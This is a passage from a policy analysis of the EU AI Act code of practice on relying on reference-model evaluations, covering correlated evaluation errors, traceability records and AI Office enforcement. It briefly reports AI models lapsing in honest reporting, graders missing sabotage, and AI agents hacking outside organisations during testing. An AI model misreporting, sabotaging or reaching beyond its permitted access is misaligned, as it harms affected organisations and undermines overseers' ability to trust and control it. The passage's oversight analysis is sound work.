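- Anthropic tested Mythos 5 separately and used its predecessor, Opus 4.8, only as a yardstick for misaligned behaviour.
- OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra on the same alignment tests. It would have missed the newer model's lapses in honest reporting if it had relied on the older model's scores.

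None of these examples shows that a company used Appendix 2, and the public might not know if one had.

### When shared evidence fails

When several models rely on the same evidence, one mistake can affect all of them. Suppose five models each depend on an assessment that has a 5% chance of being seriously wrong. If the assessments are separate and their errors independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 23%, but the chance that all five are wrong is only about 1 in 3 million. If all five models share one assessment, the average number of wrongly assessed models stays the same, but the chance that all five are wrong rises to 5%.

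The mistake can also be in how the models are tested. If benchmark answers leaked into the reference model's training data, its score would be too high, and more capable successors could appear no more capable. A grader that overlooks one kind of sabotage would overlook it in every version. Competing companies that use the same benchmark could all make the same error, even though their models are unrelated.

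The code partly allows for this. A serious incident involving a reference model is a reason to update the reports on models that depend on it, because the code's definition of a "similar model" includes both. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to either find another suitable reference for each dependent model or complete everything it had skipped. The dependent models can stay on the market during that time, unless the developer finds their risks unacceptable.

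Six months is reasonable if the problem is missing paperwork, but too long if someone has discovered that the reference model is dangerous. A developer that releases a model every eight weeks could put out three more versions before the deadline. The time allowed should depend on why the reference lost its status. If it was found to be dangerous, every dependent model should be tested immediately for the same fault.

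A developer may retire a model because it is old or expensive to run, which is not evidence that it was unsafe. The developer should still keep it in working order so that testers can compare new models with it.

### Records that make a failure traceable

The code already requires developers to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, and to track the key decisions in their risk assessments. Each report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. But if a grader marked 5% of answers wrongly, five samples would contain none of the errors 77% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should for any test used as evidence for several models.

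These records let an investigator start with a new model and find its reference. After a failure, the investigator needs to go in the other direction, from a faulty test or reference to every model that relied on it. For each model and each risk, the developer could record:

1. the exact versions of the new model and the reference, including their system prompts, tools and safeguards;
2. every assessment, benchmark and grader that the claim depends on, with version numbers and dates;
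3. both models' scores, the number of questions and the margin allowed;
4. the known differences, and who judged that they didn't matter;
5. the tests that the developer skipped because of the similarity;
6. the findings that would make the claim invalid;
7. every later model that relies on this one.

Item 7 is the easiest to neglect because it has to be updated after each release. The AI Office receives all the signatories' reports, so it could build its own list across companies and tell every affected developer when a shared benchmark turns out to be faulty. No single company could do this, because none can see its competitors' full reports.

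### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Andreas Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 developers received requests (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission can also test models itself, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If it recalled a reference model as unsafe, the models that depend on it would presumably lose their reference.

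*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, October 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that the AI Office had found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, and that its requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, which began during testing.

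*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more detail, including how they had changed their risk assessments in response. If an incident changed a developer's view of one model, the developer should be able to explain whether it also reconsidered the models that rely on evidence from it.

These inquiries mainly concern incidents and general compliance, and the AI Office may have little capacity to check claims of similarity as well. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each developer that received a request in August. In an open letter described by Uuk, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own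 declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results.

The AI Office could check some claims under Appendix 2 without new tests, by asking for the seven records above and recalculating the comparison from the scores and the number of questions. Cornelißen notes that developers who give false, incomplete or misleading answers to such requests can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
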